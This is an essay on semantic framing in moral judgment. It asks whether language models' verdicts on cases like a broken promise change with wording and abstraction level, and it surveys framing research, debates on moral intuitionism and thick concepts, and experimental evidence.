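# Semantic framing in moral evaluation: can language models separate moral content from abstraction level and emotional tone?

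## What is varied, and what separability means

Semantic framing is the choice of wording and level of generality in describing a case. In moral evaluation, the case concerns an act, which is judged wrong, acceptable, or somewhere in between. Large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text, now routinely make such judgments because people describe their quarrels to them and ask who was at fault. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) points out that a model with only the description to go on cannot find out what the teller omitted.

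Every description of a case combines moral content and presentation. The moral content is the facts that bear on whether the act is right or wrong: who did what to whom, why, and with what result. Presentation is everything else in the description, assuming it can change without changing the moral content. Researchers want to know whether a model's verdict still depends on the content when the presentation changes, and whether anyone can separate the two at all.

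### Nine versions of one broken promise

Tom promised Maria that he would help her move house on Saturday. That morning a friend offered him a ticket to a football match. Tom went to the match, and Maria moved her furniture alone.

The table presents this case at three abstraction levels. The concrete version describes a particular event, the abstract version describes a general type of act, and the philosophical version states the problem in the vocabulary of moral theory. The columns vary the emotional valence, which is how favourable, neutral or unfavourable the wording feels. After each version, a model would get the same question: how acceptable was the act, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable)?

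| | Sympathetic | Neutral | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Concrete** | Tom had promised to help Maria move house on Saturday. That morning a friend offered him a ticket to the match, and who could resist? He went, and Maria managed the furniture on her own. | Tom promised Maria that he would help her move house on Saturday. That morning a friend offered him a ticket to a football match. He went to the match, and Maria moved her furniture alone. | Tom gave Maria his word that he would help her move house on Saturday. That morning a friend waved a football ticket at him and he dumped her for it. Maria had to drag her furniture out alone. |
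| **Abstract** | Someone has promised to help a friend with a heavy job. On the day a lovely outing comes up, and they understandably take it. The friend gets the job done alone. | A person promises to help a friend with a heavy job. On the day someone offers the person an outing. The person accepts, and the friend does the job alone. | A person swears to help a friend with a heavy job, then ditches the friend on the day for a bit of fun. The friend has to slog through it alone. |
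| **Philosophical** | An agent with a promissory obligation to a friend meets, on the day of performance, a welcome good incompatible with it. The agent, whose own good has its claims too, pursues it. The promisee carries the burden alone. | An agent with a promissory obligation to a friend meets, on the day of performance, an opportunity for enjoyment incompatible with it. The agent takes the opportunity. The promisee carries the burden alone. | An agent with a promissory obligation to a friend meets, on the day of performance, a mere pleasure incompatible with it. The agent betrays the obligation for the pleasure and dumps the burden on the promisee. |

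It is hard to keep the moral content the same throughout such a grid. Moving down a column, each version gives fewer facts. The abstract version covers Tom's football match, but it also covers a sister's once-in-a-lifetime concert, and a reader may imagine whatever example comes to mind. Moving across a row, a writer can easily add an excuse when making the tone sympathetic. "Tom had had a dreadful week" would sound like a kinder way to tell the story, but it adds a fact about why he went. The word "betrays" is also a problem because it both describes and condemns what he did (philosophers call such words thick terms).

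Experimenters therefore need to test whether a rewrite preserves the content. Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, set two conditions for a useful change. It must preserve the morally relevant structure of the case, since otherwise a different answer might be correct. If used as a stress test, it must also be strong enough to plausibly change a model's answer, since stability under a trivial change is poor evidence of robustness. Kilov and colleagues had two experts check a sample of the added details, and by the thirtieth case they agreed almost completely that the additions were irrelevant. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two reviewers audit 100 rewritten dilemmas. Both judged that every rewrite kept the core conflict, though 6 per cent failed some other check, for example because the tone had shifted.

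Such checks establish that careful readers agree, but those readers could still be wrong. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), whose researchers also reviewed their material by hand, acknowledges that moral irrelevance is "highly subjective and contextual".

The abstraction level of a case can differ from that of the words used to describe it. "It is wrong to throw rocks at dogs" states a general rule in concrete words, and "On Saturday Tom put his freedom before his loyalty to Maria" reports a particular event in abstract ones. A common shortcut for measuring abstraction misses this difference because it scores the concreteness of individual words. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (2025) scores the arguments that models produced this way, using a published list that rates English words from 1 for the most abstract, such as "freedom", to 5 for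 the most concrete, such as "rock".

### Three things that go by the name of valence

Studies of emotion in moral cases differ in what they vary, and a finding about one kind of variation may not apply to another.

The simplest manipulation is to name the narrator's emotion. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, took short first-person accounts and added an emotion with a fixed template, so that one version begins "Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy" and another begins with remorse. They used six positive and six negative emotions and allowed no explanation of why the narrator felt that way. Tom's case would become "Feeling remorse, I went to the match instead of helping Maria move." The act is the same, but the reader now learns something about Tom's state of mind. Remorse suggests that he knows he let Maria down, and many people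 would blame him less for that. In Saim and Jiang's comparison study, all four human raters found acts more acceptable, on average, when remorse was added.

A different manipulation makes a victim's suffering vivid. In one dilemma from *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026), a gang holds hostages, and killing its leader is the only way to save them. The emotional version adds a recording of the hostages' "terrified screams and desperate pleas for help". For Maria, the equivalent might be tears on the staircase, next to a wardrobe she could not lift. Sauter and Schirmer class this as morally relevant context, which is reasonable because a reader may learn from the screams how badly someone is suffering. Vivid suffering can also make an act seem better or worse, depending on the plot. The hostages' screams count in favor of breaking the rule against killing,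 because the killing would end their suffering, whereas Maria's tears count against Tom, who caused them.

The columns of the grid vary the writer's stance towards the person judged. The feeling is the writer's, not Tom's or Maria's, and it shows in the choice of "dumped her" over "went to the match". The closest published manipulations come from van Nuenen and Sachdeva, who worked with posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. In some versions they retold the post without the forum's idiom, in the first or third person. In others they added a line of self-presentation, such as "I don't think I did anything wrong here" or "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing".

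The last of those lines colours the story, but it also reports what other people think. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva therefore separate edits that preserve the dilemma from edits that augment it, where a new verdict may be a reasonable response to new evidence. A hostile verb is hard to classify because it adds no event but conveys the opinion of somebody who presumably knows what happened.

### Invariance, additive shift and interaction

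Let V(c, a, v) be the verdict on moral content c, presented at abstraction level a with emotional valence v. V can be a rating on a scale or the share of runs in which a model chooses a particular act.

**Strict invariance** means that presentation makes no difference:

V(c, a, v) = V(c) for every a and every v.

All nine versions of Tom's case would get the same rating.

**An additive shift** means that presentation does make a difference, but the same difference for every case:

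V(c, a, v) = f(c) + g(a) + h(v).

Here f(c) is the contribution of the content, while g(a) and h(v) are fixed amounts that the abstraction level and the valence add or take away. A model of this kind is not invariant. It is still separable, meaning that an observer can tell the effect of presentation apart from the effect of content. Someone who knows that hostile wording costs every case a point and a half can add the point and a half back. The equation has another useful consequence. If two cases c₁ and c₂ come in the same presentation, then g(a) and h(v) cancel when one verdict is subtracted from the other:

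V(c₁, a, v) − V(c₂, a, v) = f(c₁) − f(c₂).

The gap between two cases is therefore the same in every presentation, and their order can never change.

**An interaction** is present when no choice of f, g and h reproduces the verdicts, because the effect of presentation differs from case to case. Subtracting a constant therefore cannot remove that effect.

The effects of abstraction level and valence might depend on each other. For example, hostile words could lower the score by two points in a concrete story and not at all in a philosophical problem. The sum of three terms would then fail, but V(c, a, v) = f(c) + k(a, v) might still hold, with the same k for every case. If it did, content would still be separable from presentation. Only an interaction that involves c threatens separability in this sense.

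### A worked example with invented ratings

In a second case, Tom again breaks his promise to Maria, but this time because he is driving an injured neighbour to hospital. Each case appears as a concrete story, once in neutral words and once in hostile words. The ratings below are invented. Each stands for an average over many runs on the scale from 1 to 7.

*Invented ratings, model A: hostile wording lowers both cases equally*

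| Case | Neutral | Hostile | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom goes to the match | 3.0 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Tom drives the neighbour to hospital | 5.0 | 3.5 | −1.5 |

*Invented ratings, model B: hostile wording reverses the order*

| Case | Neutral | Hostile | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom goes to the match | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Tom drives the neighbour to hospital | 5.0 | 2.0 | −3.0 |

Model A fits the additive formula with h(hostile) = −1.5. It rates the hospital trip two points above the football match in both wordings, so its ratings still reflect the difference between a good reason and a poor one. Model B doesn't fit the formula, because h(hostile) would have to equal both 0 and −3. In the hostile wording, it rates the hospital trip below the football match.

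The average change is −1.5 in both tables. If a rating below 4 counts as "unacceptable", only the verdict on the hospital trip changes category in each table. A study that reported only the average shift, or only the share of changed verdicts, could not distinguish the two models. The same caution applies to Sauter and Schirmer's real result that, across 22 models, the average shift was about the same size whatever a model's starting point. Each of those averages pools many cases, so the result doesn't show whether the shift varies between cases.

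A reversal of order is stronger evidence of an interaction than a change in the gap between cases, because the limits of the scale can produce a change in the gap. Suppose that a third case starts at 2.0 and hostile wording pushes every case down by 1.5. The scale stops at 1, so the third case's recorded drop is only one point, and the gap between it and higher-rated cases shrinks even though the wording affected them all equally. Stretching the bottom of the scale would correct this distortion, but it would not remove model B's reversal, because any rescaling that keeps higher ratings higher also keeps the reversed order.

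Saim and Jiang included a measure of this kind in one of their experiments, using sets of four nearly identical claims, two reasonable and two unreasonable. For instance, it is reasonable to expect one's boyfriend to pay for dinner because it is an anniversary, but not because one has cheated on him. They call it a contrast collapse when an added emotion narrows the gap between the reasonable and unreasonable pairs, and a contrast flip when it reverses their order. In their illustration, the reasonable claims fall from 5.5 to 4.0 while the unreasonable ones rise from 3.0 to 4.5, so the gap changes from +2.5 to −0.5. By the argument above, a collapse is ambiguous evidence of interaction, but a flip is much better evidence, provided the original gap was too wide for chance to have closed.

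### Flip rate and noise floor

Most experiments report a simpler measure, the flip rate, which is the share of cases whose verdict changes category when the presentation changes. What counts as a flip depends on the categories. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva sort verdicts into five, so a move from "no one at fault" to "other at fault" is a flip even though the narrator is not blamed in either verdict. Sauter and Schirmer measure how often a model chooses the act that breaks a moral rule and count a flip when that probability crosses 0.5, so a move from 0.49 to 0.51 counts but a move from 0.55 to 0.95 does not. A small uniform shift will produce many flips among borderline cases and few among clear ones, which is why Sauter and Schirmer also report how many cases lie close to the threshold.

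Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can give different verdicts on an identical prompt. The rate at which this happens is the noise floor, and only flips above that rate are evidence that presentation affects the verdict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran each original dilemma three times. The share of dilemmas on which the three verdicts did not all agree ranged from 3.9 per cent for GPT-4.1 to 13.4 per cent for DeepSeek V3.

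Their comparison is somewhat generous to the models. The flip rate compares one new verdict with the most common of the three originals, while the noise baseline counts any disagreement among the three originals, which is more likely to happen by chance. If a model gives its usual answer to a case 95 per cent of the time and one particular other answer the rest of the time, three runs will fail to agree about 14 per cent of the time, but a new run will differ from the majority of three earlier ones only about 6 per cent of the time. A flip rate of 10 per cent would therefore look like noise against the first figure and like a real effect against the second.

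When the verdict is a rate, the correction is different. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) ran each wording of their ambiguous cases 100 times. If the true rate of a choice is 50 per cent, the rate measured over 100 runs has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, so even identical prompts would appear to differ. They subtract the variance expected from chance, p(1 − p)/n for a rate p and n runs, and attribute the remainder to wording.

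### Why a good judge must also change its mind

A judge that answers 4 to every question satisfies V(c, a, v) = V(c) perfectly but is useless. Kilov and colleagues make this point about their own test, in which models list the morally relevant features of a case with and without distracting material. A model that always produced the same generic list would score as perfectly invariant while showing no moral sensitivity. To guard against a related error, they measured how similar a model's answers are for unrelated cases. On a scale where 1 is the closest possible match, the average was between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model, so a similarity of 0.6 between answers to two versions of one case would not be evidence of stability.

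Libert and colleagues include both demands in their definition of a coherent policy, which gives the same verdict while the morally relevant features stay the same and responds when they change. In one of their simulated settings, a technical-support agent decides whether to recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer. They wrote five paraphrases of the scene and combined each with five prices, from a trivial fee to half the customer's monthly pension. The rate of recommending the upgrade should stay the same across paraphrases. As the price rises, the rate may stay the same or change, but it should not go down and then up again.

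A test of separability also requires crossing wording with facts in this way, to show whether a paraphrase has the same effect at every price. Their stability score averages the spread between paraphrases over the price levels, so a wording that always adds 20 points can get the same score as one that adds 20 at one price and removes 20 at another.

How to interpret a moral verdict that changes with the presentation of a case depends on which of three main views of presentation one holds. The first is that presentation should not change the verdict, so any departure from V(c, a, v) = V(c) beyond noise is a mistake by the judge. The second is that presentation is part of the moral content, so c does not really stay fixed while a and v vary. The third, a claim about how current models work, is that they judge the presentation along with the case, and there may be no separate verdict on the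 bare facts for an experimenter to recover.

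## The view that presentation should not change a moral verdict

Suppose a judge excuses Tom when his act is described sympathetically and condemns him when the same act is described with hostility. If presentation should not change a moral verdict, at least one of those verdicts is mistaken. This view is about how judges should behave, so evidence that people often fall short does not refute it. Its best-known form is description invariance, the principle in decision-making research that two descriptions of the same options should lead to the same choice.

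### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, treat this as a basic requirement of rational choice. They asked people to imagine an outbreak of disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group chose between two programs:

- Program A: 200 people will be saved.
- Program B: a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody.

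Another group read the same story but got these options:

- Program C: 400 people will die.
- Program D: a one-in-three chance that nobody dies, and a two-in-three chance that all 600 do.

Programs A and C describe the same outcome in different words, since saving 200 out of 600 people leaves 400 to die, and the same is true of B and D. Yet 72 per cent of the first group favoured A, while only 22 per cent of the second favoured C. McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) point out in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* that anyone who favours A should also favour C unless the two differ in some morally relevant way.

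A reasonable person could choose either program. The gamble saves 200 people on average (a third of 600), as many as the safe program saves for certain. But it is hard to defend preferring the safe program when the text counts survivors and the gamble when it counts deaths. In *Choices, Values, and Frames*, Kahneman and Tversky (1984) trace this pattern to a general tendency to avoid risk over gains and seek it over losses.

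In their 1981 paper, Tversky and Kahneman compare framing effects to visual perspective, where a change of viewpoint can reverse which of two objects looks larger. An observer who understands perspective doesn't conclude that the objects changed size. People sometimes seem to accept the same correction for choices. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman report that people obey invariance when its application is transparent and often violate it otherwise. They call the rule "normatively essential but descriptively invalid".

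### Like cases alike

In the disease problem, people choose which program they prefer. Extending the argument to verdicts of right and wrong requires a premise about moral judgment, and the British philosopher R. M. Hare supplied one, which he called universalizability. It holds that anyone who judges an act wrong is committed to the same judgment about any other act that is like it in every relevant respect. Suppose that Ben made the same promise as Tom and broke it for the same football match, in circumstances that were the same in every relevant respect. Someone who says that Tom acted wrongly and Ben did not is unfair to Tom and, on Hare's account, also misuses the word "wrong", because this commitment is part of its meaning.

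On this view, two descriptions of the same act should receive the same moral verdict, because the act is the same. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, uses the trolley problem as an example. A runaway trolley will kill five workmen unless someone turns it onto a side track, where it will kill one. A person who thinks that turning the trolley is wrong should still think so when someone tells the story in a Scottish accent. By the same reasoning, she argues, it should not matter whether the story is worded in terms of saving the five or killing the one. In experiments, however, people are more willing to turn the trolley when the wording is about saving.

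Universalizability only requires consistency. A harsh judge and a lenient one can both satisfy it, and a judge who violates it can become consistent by changing a verdict or finding a relevant difference between the cases.

### Sinnott-Armstrong's argument

In 2008 the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong used framing effects to attack moral intuitionism, the view that we can be justified in holding some moral beliefs without inferring them from anything else. His argument, which Demaree-Cotton sets out premise by premise, runs roughly as follows:

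1. If we form moral intuitions in circumstances where they are unreliable, and we ought to know this, then they lack justification unless an inference confirms them.
2. Wherever framing affects our moral intuitions, they are unreliable.
3. Framing affects our moral intuitions in a wide range of situations.
4. We ought to be aware that it does.
5. So in those situations our moral intuitions lack justification unless an inference confirms them.

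Premise 2 is attractive because it lets us detect error without knowing the right answer. Philosophers disagree about whether turning the trolley is wrong, so nobody can score people's answers against the truth. But if the same way of forming beliefs yields "wrong" under one wording and "not wrong" under another, one of the answers must be mistaken.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found that even high levels of academic expertise in ethics did not appear to reduce framing or order effects in the scenarios they tested.

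Premise 1 concerns the justification of beliefs, and it is an open question whether a language model has beliefs in the relevant sense. Premise 2 is easier to apply to a model because it requires only two contradictory verdicts on the same case.

### How many judgments survive rewording?

Demaree-Cotton accepts premise 1 but objects that premises 2 and 3 don't account for the size of the effect. Our eyesight is also sometimes wrong, but nobody concludes that we must distrust everything we see. In her amended version, intuitions are unreliable if framing is *sufficiently likely to determine* them (premise 2), and this happens in many circumstances (premise 3). She counts a frame as determining a belief if the person would have formed a contradictory belief had only the frame been different.

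Demaree-Cotton estimates how often framing changes a judgment by subtracting percentages. In one experiment, Nick lies to Kathy about a defect in the car he is selling her. Participants read versions in which the two are strangers, acquaintances or friends. When the version about strangers came first, 88 per cent judged the lie worse between friends than between strangers. When the version about friends came first, 66 per cent did. The difference is 22 points, so she infers that 78 per cent would have given the same answer in either order. Across the studies she collected, the average was 80 per cent. Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested that a 45 per cent probability of error is enough to defeat justification, and she concludes that the evidence points to a probability well below that.

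However, her figure is an upper limit on stability, because subtracting one percentage from another cancels out changes in opposite directions. In the car experiment, 12 per cent withheld the judgment in one order and 34 per cent in the other. If nobody would have withheld it in both orders, 46 per cent would change their answer with the order, not 22 per cent.

One study in her table shows how large opposite shifts can cancel out. Participants judged whether a man must shoot one captive to save the others. Among non-philosophers, 19 per cent said that he must when the text called the man "you", and 53 per cent when it called him "Jim". Among philosophers, the share fell from 36 per cent to 9. In a sample with equal numbers of each group, the share would rise from 27.5 to 31 per cent, and subtracting one figure from the other would suggest that almost nobody had changed their mind.

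Stable answers can also be wrong, since a person may give the same wrong answer under both wordings. A person who switches between contradictory answers is wrong under only one of the wordings, so a flip rate of 20 per cent implies an error rate of at least 10 per cent, averaged over the two. Framing studies can therefore establish a minimum error rate, but not how far the true rate exceeds it.

McDonald and colleagues pooled far more evidence, from 109 articles with 49,564 participants. They looked only at valence framing, by which they mean describing outcomes positively (lives saved) or negatively (lives lost). In studies that gave each version to a different group, the average effect was half a standard deviation (d = 0.50). It fell to 0.22 after they adjusted for small studies with weak results that probably went unpublished.

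Suppose a case divides people evenly under one wording, and the strength of their opinions follows a bell curve. An effect of 0.50 would turn the even split into about 69 to 31, and an effect of 0.22 into about 59 to 41. The larger shift is close to the 20 points that Demaree-Cotton found on average, so the two sides disagree more about how to interpret the effect than about its size. McDonald and colleagues argue that her method does not measure the probability that a frame determines a random individual's judgment, and that moral intuitions are less reliable than she suggests. They add that the amount of unreliability we should tolerate depends on how serious a mistake would be.

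Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, tested the same people under different frames to measure the effects on individuals directly. They conclude that their results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments, a narrower claim than one about moral intuitions in general. The philosopher Joshua May has argued instead that framing affects only a minority of moral judgments, and in small ways. McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019), in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, reply that framing would be a problem for moral beliefs even if May's estimates were right.

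The figures support the claim that most people's verdicts on a typical case survive rewording, but they don't support extending that claim to every case. In one trolley study, 94 per cent found it acceptable to turn the trolley when that case came first, and 78 per cent when it came after a case in which the only way to save the five is to push a man off a footbridge. Approval of the push was 46 per cent in one order and 48 per cent in the other. The effect of order therefore depended on the case, which makes it an interaction rather than an additive shift. Demaree-Cotton expects verdicts to be more stable on everyday questions about which people hold firm opinions than on such dilemmas. The meta-analysis gives this only weak support. The effect was 0.43 when no lives were at stake and 0.51 when they were, and the difference was not statistically significant.

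Framing can also weaken a verdict without moving it to a different category. Andow argues in *Reliable but not home free?* that framing poses a problem for moral philosophy if it changes how strongly people hold an intuition, even when they keep it. Strict invariance rules out this kind of change too.

Demaree-Cotton later rejected part of her own analysis. In *Analyzing debunking arguments in moral psychology*, a commentary on May's work, she imagines someone who thinks carefully about a case only because they are angry about something unrelated. In a cheerful mood, the same person would have daydreamed and given a different answer. She argues that the careful verdict is still justified because justification depends on the process that produced the verdict. If a verdict changes between two conditions, something went wrong in at least one of them, but the change alone doesn't show which verdict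 to distrust.

### What invariance asks of a language model

Suppose Tom and Ben each ask a language model whether they were wrong to go to the match. Tom writes well, and his lapse sounds minor. Ben is writing in his second language, and his blunt account makes the same act sound callous. If both men give the model the same facts, it should give them the same verdict.

This view rests on fairness as well as consistency. Blame should depend on what a person did, and Tom's prose is not part of what he did to Maria. Skill with words depends heavily on schooling, practice and whether someone is writing in their first language. A model that responds to it gives a further, undeserved advantage to people who already have those advantages. Maria also loses, because Tom's skilful telling makes her complaint seem less serious and, unlike the other side in a court case, she has no chance to respond.

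Separability is not enough for the people who ask for a rating. A researcher can correct the ratings for a known shift, but Ben sees only the rating he gets.

Invariance allows the model to answer the two men in different tones. It can be gentler with a user who sounds distressed, as long as its view of the act stays the same. Its verdict can also change when the stated facts differ. Skilled writers often know which facts will help them. If Ben missed the move because he was driving an injured neighbour to hospital but forgets to mention it, the model judges a different case than it would if he had. Fairness then gives the model a reason to ask Ben why he didn't come, which invariance alone does not.

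### When do two descriptions have the same moral content?

The argument so far assumes that we can tell when two descriptions differ only in presentation. In the disease problem, we can tell mostly by arithmetic. McDonald and colleagues included a study only if its positive and negative versions had the same expected value, meaning the same average outcome. This check is useful but not sufficient, because Programs A and B also have the same expected value, even though A is a certain rescue and B is a gamble. Programs A and C are the same option because they lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities.

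No calculation of this kind can show that "dumped her for it" has the same moral content as "went to the match". It would be circular to say that two descriptions have the same content when a good judge gives them the same verdict, because any changed verdict could then count as proof that the content had changed, and no judge could ever fail. A defender of invariance needs a test that does not rely on the verdicts.

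Researchers usually rely on expert agreement to decide which changes in presentation are morally irrelevant, but experts disagree about some of the changes that experimenters make. Sinnott-Armstrong considers it morally irrelevant whether the man who must decide about the captives is "Jim" or "you". Demaree-Cotton doubts this, because readers know a good deal about their own motives and abilities and nothing about Jim's. If she is right, the 34-point shift among non-philosophers may be a sensible response to a different case. The same dispute applies to experiments that retell a user's story to a model in the third person.

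Another approach is to ask people which facts matter rather than what the verdict should be. Dabbagh, in *Intuitions about moral relevance*, discusses a study in which framing did not affect people's intuitions about which features of a scenario are morally relevant. If that result holds widely, experimenters could ask one group to list the relevant facts, then treat two descriptions as equivalent if they agree on all of those facts. The experimenters would still have to decide whether "dumped" conveys a fact on the list, such as indifference to Maria, or only the writer's disapproval.

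A judge could also look at both descriptions together. Someone who sees Program A next to Program C and agrees that they are the same can recognise the inconsistency without help from a moral theory. An experimenter could show a language model both versions of Tom's story and ask whether any difference between them is relevant to the verdict. But comparison can change moral judgments. In *Moral preference reversals*, participants who rated acts separately thought it worse to kill one person directly to save many than to kill one indirectly to save a few. When they considered the two acts together, they thought the indirect killing was worse.

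The case for invariance is strongest where hardly anyone would claim that the facts have changed, as with a different accent or a corrected spelling mistake. A judge who reacts to a hostile verb is easier to defend, because the choice of verb may carry information. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) regard framing effects in general as a sensible response to messages that carry different information.

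## The view that presentation is part of the moral content

A reader who is told that Tom "dumped" Maria for a football ticket may infer that he hardly cared about her, which a reader who is told that he "went to the match" has less reason to believe. If the first reader judges Tom more harshly, people who hold this view see no mistake, because the two readers had different evidence.

Philosophers have argued for this view from the meaning of moral words, and psychologists from what speakers reveal when they choose between wordings.

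### Can anyone describe cruelty in neutral words?

"Selfish" and "cruel" are thick terms. Calling an act selfish usually condemns it, but also conveys something about what happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains that an act can only be selfish if the agent gives herself some priority over others. Thin terms such as "wrong" and "bad" evaluate an act but convey very little else about it.

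It may seem easy to produce a neutral version of a thick term by keeping the description and dropping the condemnation. John McDowell argued in 1981 that this is not always possible. Bernard Williams, who introduced the phrase "thick concept" in 1985, took up the argument, and Hilary Putnam also held that description and evaluation are fused in such concepts. The argument, usually called the disentangling argument, has two premises:

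1. If a thick concept consisted of a neutral description that covers exactly the right acts, plus an evaluation, then someone could learn which acts the word applies to without understanding why people use it to praise or condemn.
2. Nobody could learn this.
3. So thick concepts do not consist of two such parts.

The case for premise 2 usually starts with an outsider, such as the one in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* who has to predict what a community will call "chaste" next without understanding the sexual morality behind the word. Williams thought an anthropologist could make such predictions without sharing the community's values, but only by imagining what it is like to hold them.

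"Cruel" raises the same problem. People call it cruel to mock a child's stammer, to leave a dog in a hot car, or to tell a dying man his family has forgotten him. "Causing suffering" covers all three, but it also covers dentistry. "Causing needless suffering" excludes dentistry, but applying it requires a moral judgment about which purposes are worth the suffering. McDowell's followers conclude that only an evaluation unites cruel acts, a claim known as shapelessness. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, uses it to explain why the outsider would fail.

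### The separabilist reply

Separabilists are philosophers who think that thick concepts have distinct descriptive and evaluative parts. Their claim is about what words mean, so it differs from the claim that an observer can separate the effects of content and presentation on a verdict.

R. M. Hare rejected premise 2. He pointed out that a speaker can cancel the evaluation in a thick term with tone of voice or scare quotes, which suggests that a purely descriptive concept remains. He also thought an outsider could notice what past cases have in common and extend the word to new ones. A language model may resemble this outsider, since it can learn to apply "cruel" from examples alone, but its success would not show that the neutral facts are enough to apply the word. People who understand cruelty wrote those examples and expressed their disgust and pity throughout them.

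Simon Blackburn held that there are no thick concepts, only loaded words. On this account, people use "selfish" to condemn, but the condemnation is not part of the word's meaning. An experimenter could therefore remove the condemnation without changing the description.

Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From thick to thin*, grant premise 2 and attack premise 1. They argue that a thick term's description can be only partly specified. In one sense of the word, an act is selfish if it is wrong because of some feature it has because it favours the agent's happiness over other people's. The meaning of the word doesn't settle which feature. A strict impartialist will think it selfish to choose 10 units of happiness for oneself over 11 for others. Someone who thinks people may give their own happiness extra weight will disagree, but may still think it selfish to choose 10 over 1,000. Both are using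 the word correctly. An outsider who knew only the descriptive part could not predict what either of them would call selfish.

Their analysis of "courageous" includes a second evaluation in the description itself. It describes a courageous act as one that involves accepting harm, or the risk of it, for the sake of goods that outweigh the harm. Nobody can apply that description without deciding what counts as a good. Blomberg (2007) likewise finds, in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, that the argument assumes too much about what its opponents must believe.

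Elstein and Hurka have a good answer to McDowell, but it is little help to an experimenter who needs a neutral substitute for "cruel". They split the word into a description and a thin evaluation, and without the evaluation, the remaining phrase no longer covers the same acts. Only Hare and Blackburn offer a neutral phrase that does.

The problem is less serious when she is describing a single event. Elstein and Hurka note that most philosophers, including McDowell, accept that moral facts depend on non-moral ones, so two acts cannot differ morally unless they differ in some other way. A sufficiently full neutral account of one act would therefore settle whether it was cruel. "He left the dog in a locked car for three hours in July" gives much of that account without a thick term. But "It is wrong to be cruel to animals" is a rule about every cruel act, and it may have no neutral equivalent.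 The disentangling argument is therefore a bigger obstacle to rewriting abstract and philosophical versions of a case than to rewriting concrete ones. Even a concrete version is rarely complete, though, and a thick term may fill in what it leaves out.

Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that anyone who accepts that an act causes offence by showing a lack of respect must also accept that it is rude. If she was right, adding the thick term "rude" to a story that already describes the offence gives the reader no new information, and a judge who becomes harsher is reacting to the word alone. Critics point to words such as "lewd", because someone can agree that an act was an overt sexual display and still refuse to condemn it. Similarly, a judge who reads that Tom "betrayed" Maria can accept that he broke a promise and still question the writer's choice of word.

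### What a speaker's choice of words reveals

A listener can learn different things from two descriptions that mean exactly the same thing. The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie called this information leakage in a 2006 article. A glass that is half full is also half empty, but people are more likely to call it half empty if it was full before. A listener who hears "half empty" can therefore reasonably guess that the glass used to be full. Sher and McKenzie consider two descriptions equivalent in the sense that matters only if a listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from which one the speaker used.

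A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could affect a moral verdict. Suppose that a friend of both Tom and Maria reports what happened. Before reading the report, a judge thinks it equally likely that Tom was sorry and that he did not care. She also knows how this friend writes. When the promise-breaker did not care, the friend writes "dumped her" 60 per cent of the time and "went to the match" otherwise. When the promise-breaker was sorry, the friend writes "dumped her" only 20 per cent of the time. Bayes' rule then gives:

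P(did not care | "dumped her") = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.75

P(did not care | "went to the match") = (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.33

Suppose the judge would rate the act 2 if she knew Tom did not care and 4 if she knew he was sorry. Weighting those ratings by the probabilities gives 2.5 for the hostile report and about 3.3 for the neutral one. A careful reader should produce this gap of 0.8, even though both reports describe the same trip to the same match. Information about Tom's feelings could justify a gap of at most two points, because the judge's rating would be 2 or 4 if she knew how he felt.

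The inference depends on who is speaking. Maria's brother might write "dumped her" whatever Tom felt, in which case the phrase is no evidence about Tom. Tom's flattering account of himself is also weak evidence, because he would probably want to look good either way. Information leakage therefore does little to justify a model that favours skilful writers when they describe their own behaviour.

When a researcher assigns the wording at random, "dumped" is equally likely whether or not Tom cared, so the word carries no information about him. Participants usually don't know this, so they may mistakenly draw an inference that would be sensible in ordinary conversation.

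### A game in which only the name of the act changes

Capraro and Vanzo (2019), in *The power of moral words*, tested whether loaded language affects decisions about real money. They used the dictator game, in which one participant decides how to divide a sum with another, who has no say. In their extreme version, either the decider or the other person got the full 50 cents. The instructions stated both payoffs. After removing duplicate entries and people who failed questions about the payoffs, they had 567 participants from the United States.

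They randomly assigned people to one of six wordings and varied the order of the options. In one wording, the selfish option was "steal from the other participant" and the generous one was "don't steal". Two others used "take" and "demand" in the same way. The remaining three used "give", "donate" and "boost" for the generous option, and the selfish option was not to do so.

Overall, 14.1 per cent of participants let the other person have the money. The share was 29.5 per cent when the selfish option was called "steal" and 5.0 per cent when the generous option was called "boost". "Steal" produced significantly more generosity than every other word. The other four words fell between these two, and the differences among them were not statistically significant.

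"Steal" and "boost" differ in more than emotional tone. Keeping the money is an act under the "steal" wording but an omission under "boost", and people often judge harmful acts more severely than omissions. Comparing "steal" with "take" avoids this problem because both verbs name the selfish option. Capraro and Vanzo's regression results imply that about 15 per cent of participants were generous under "take", and that replacing it with "steal" roughly doubled that share.

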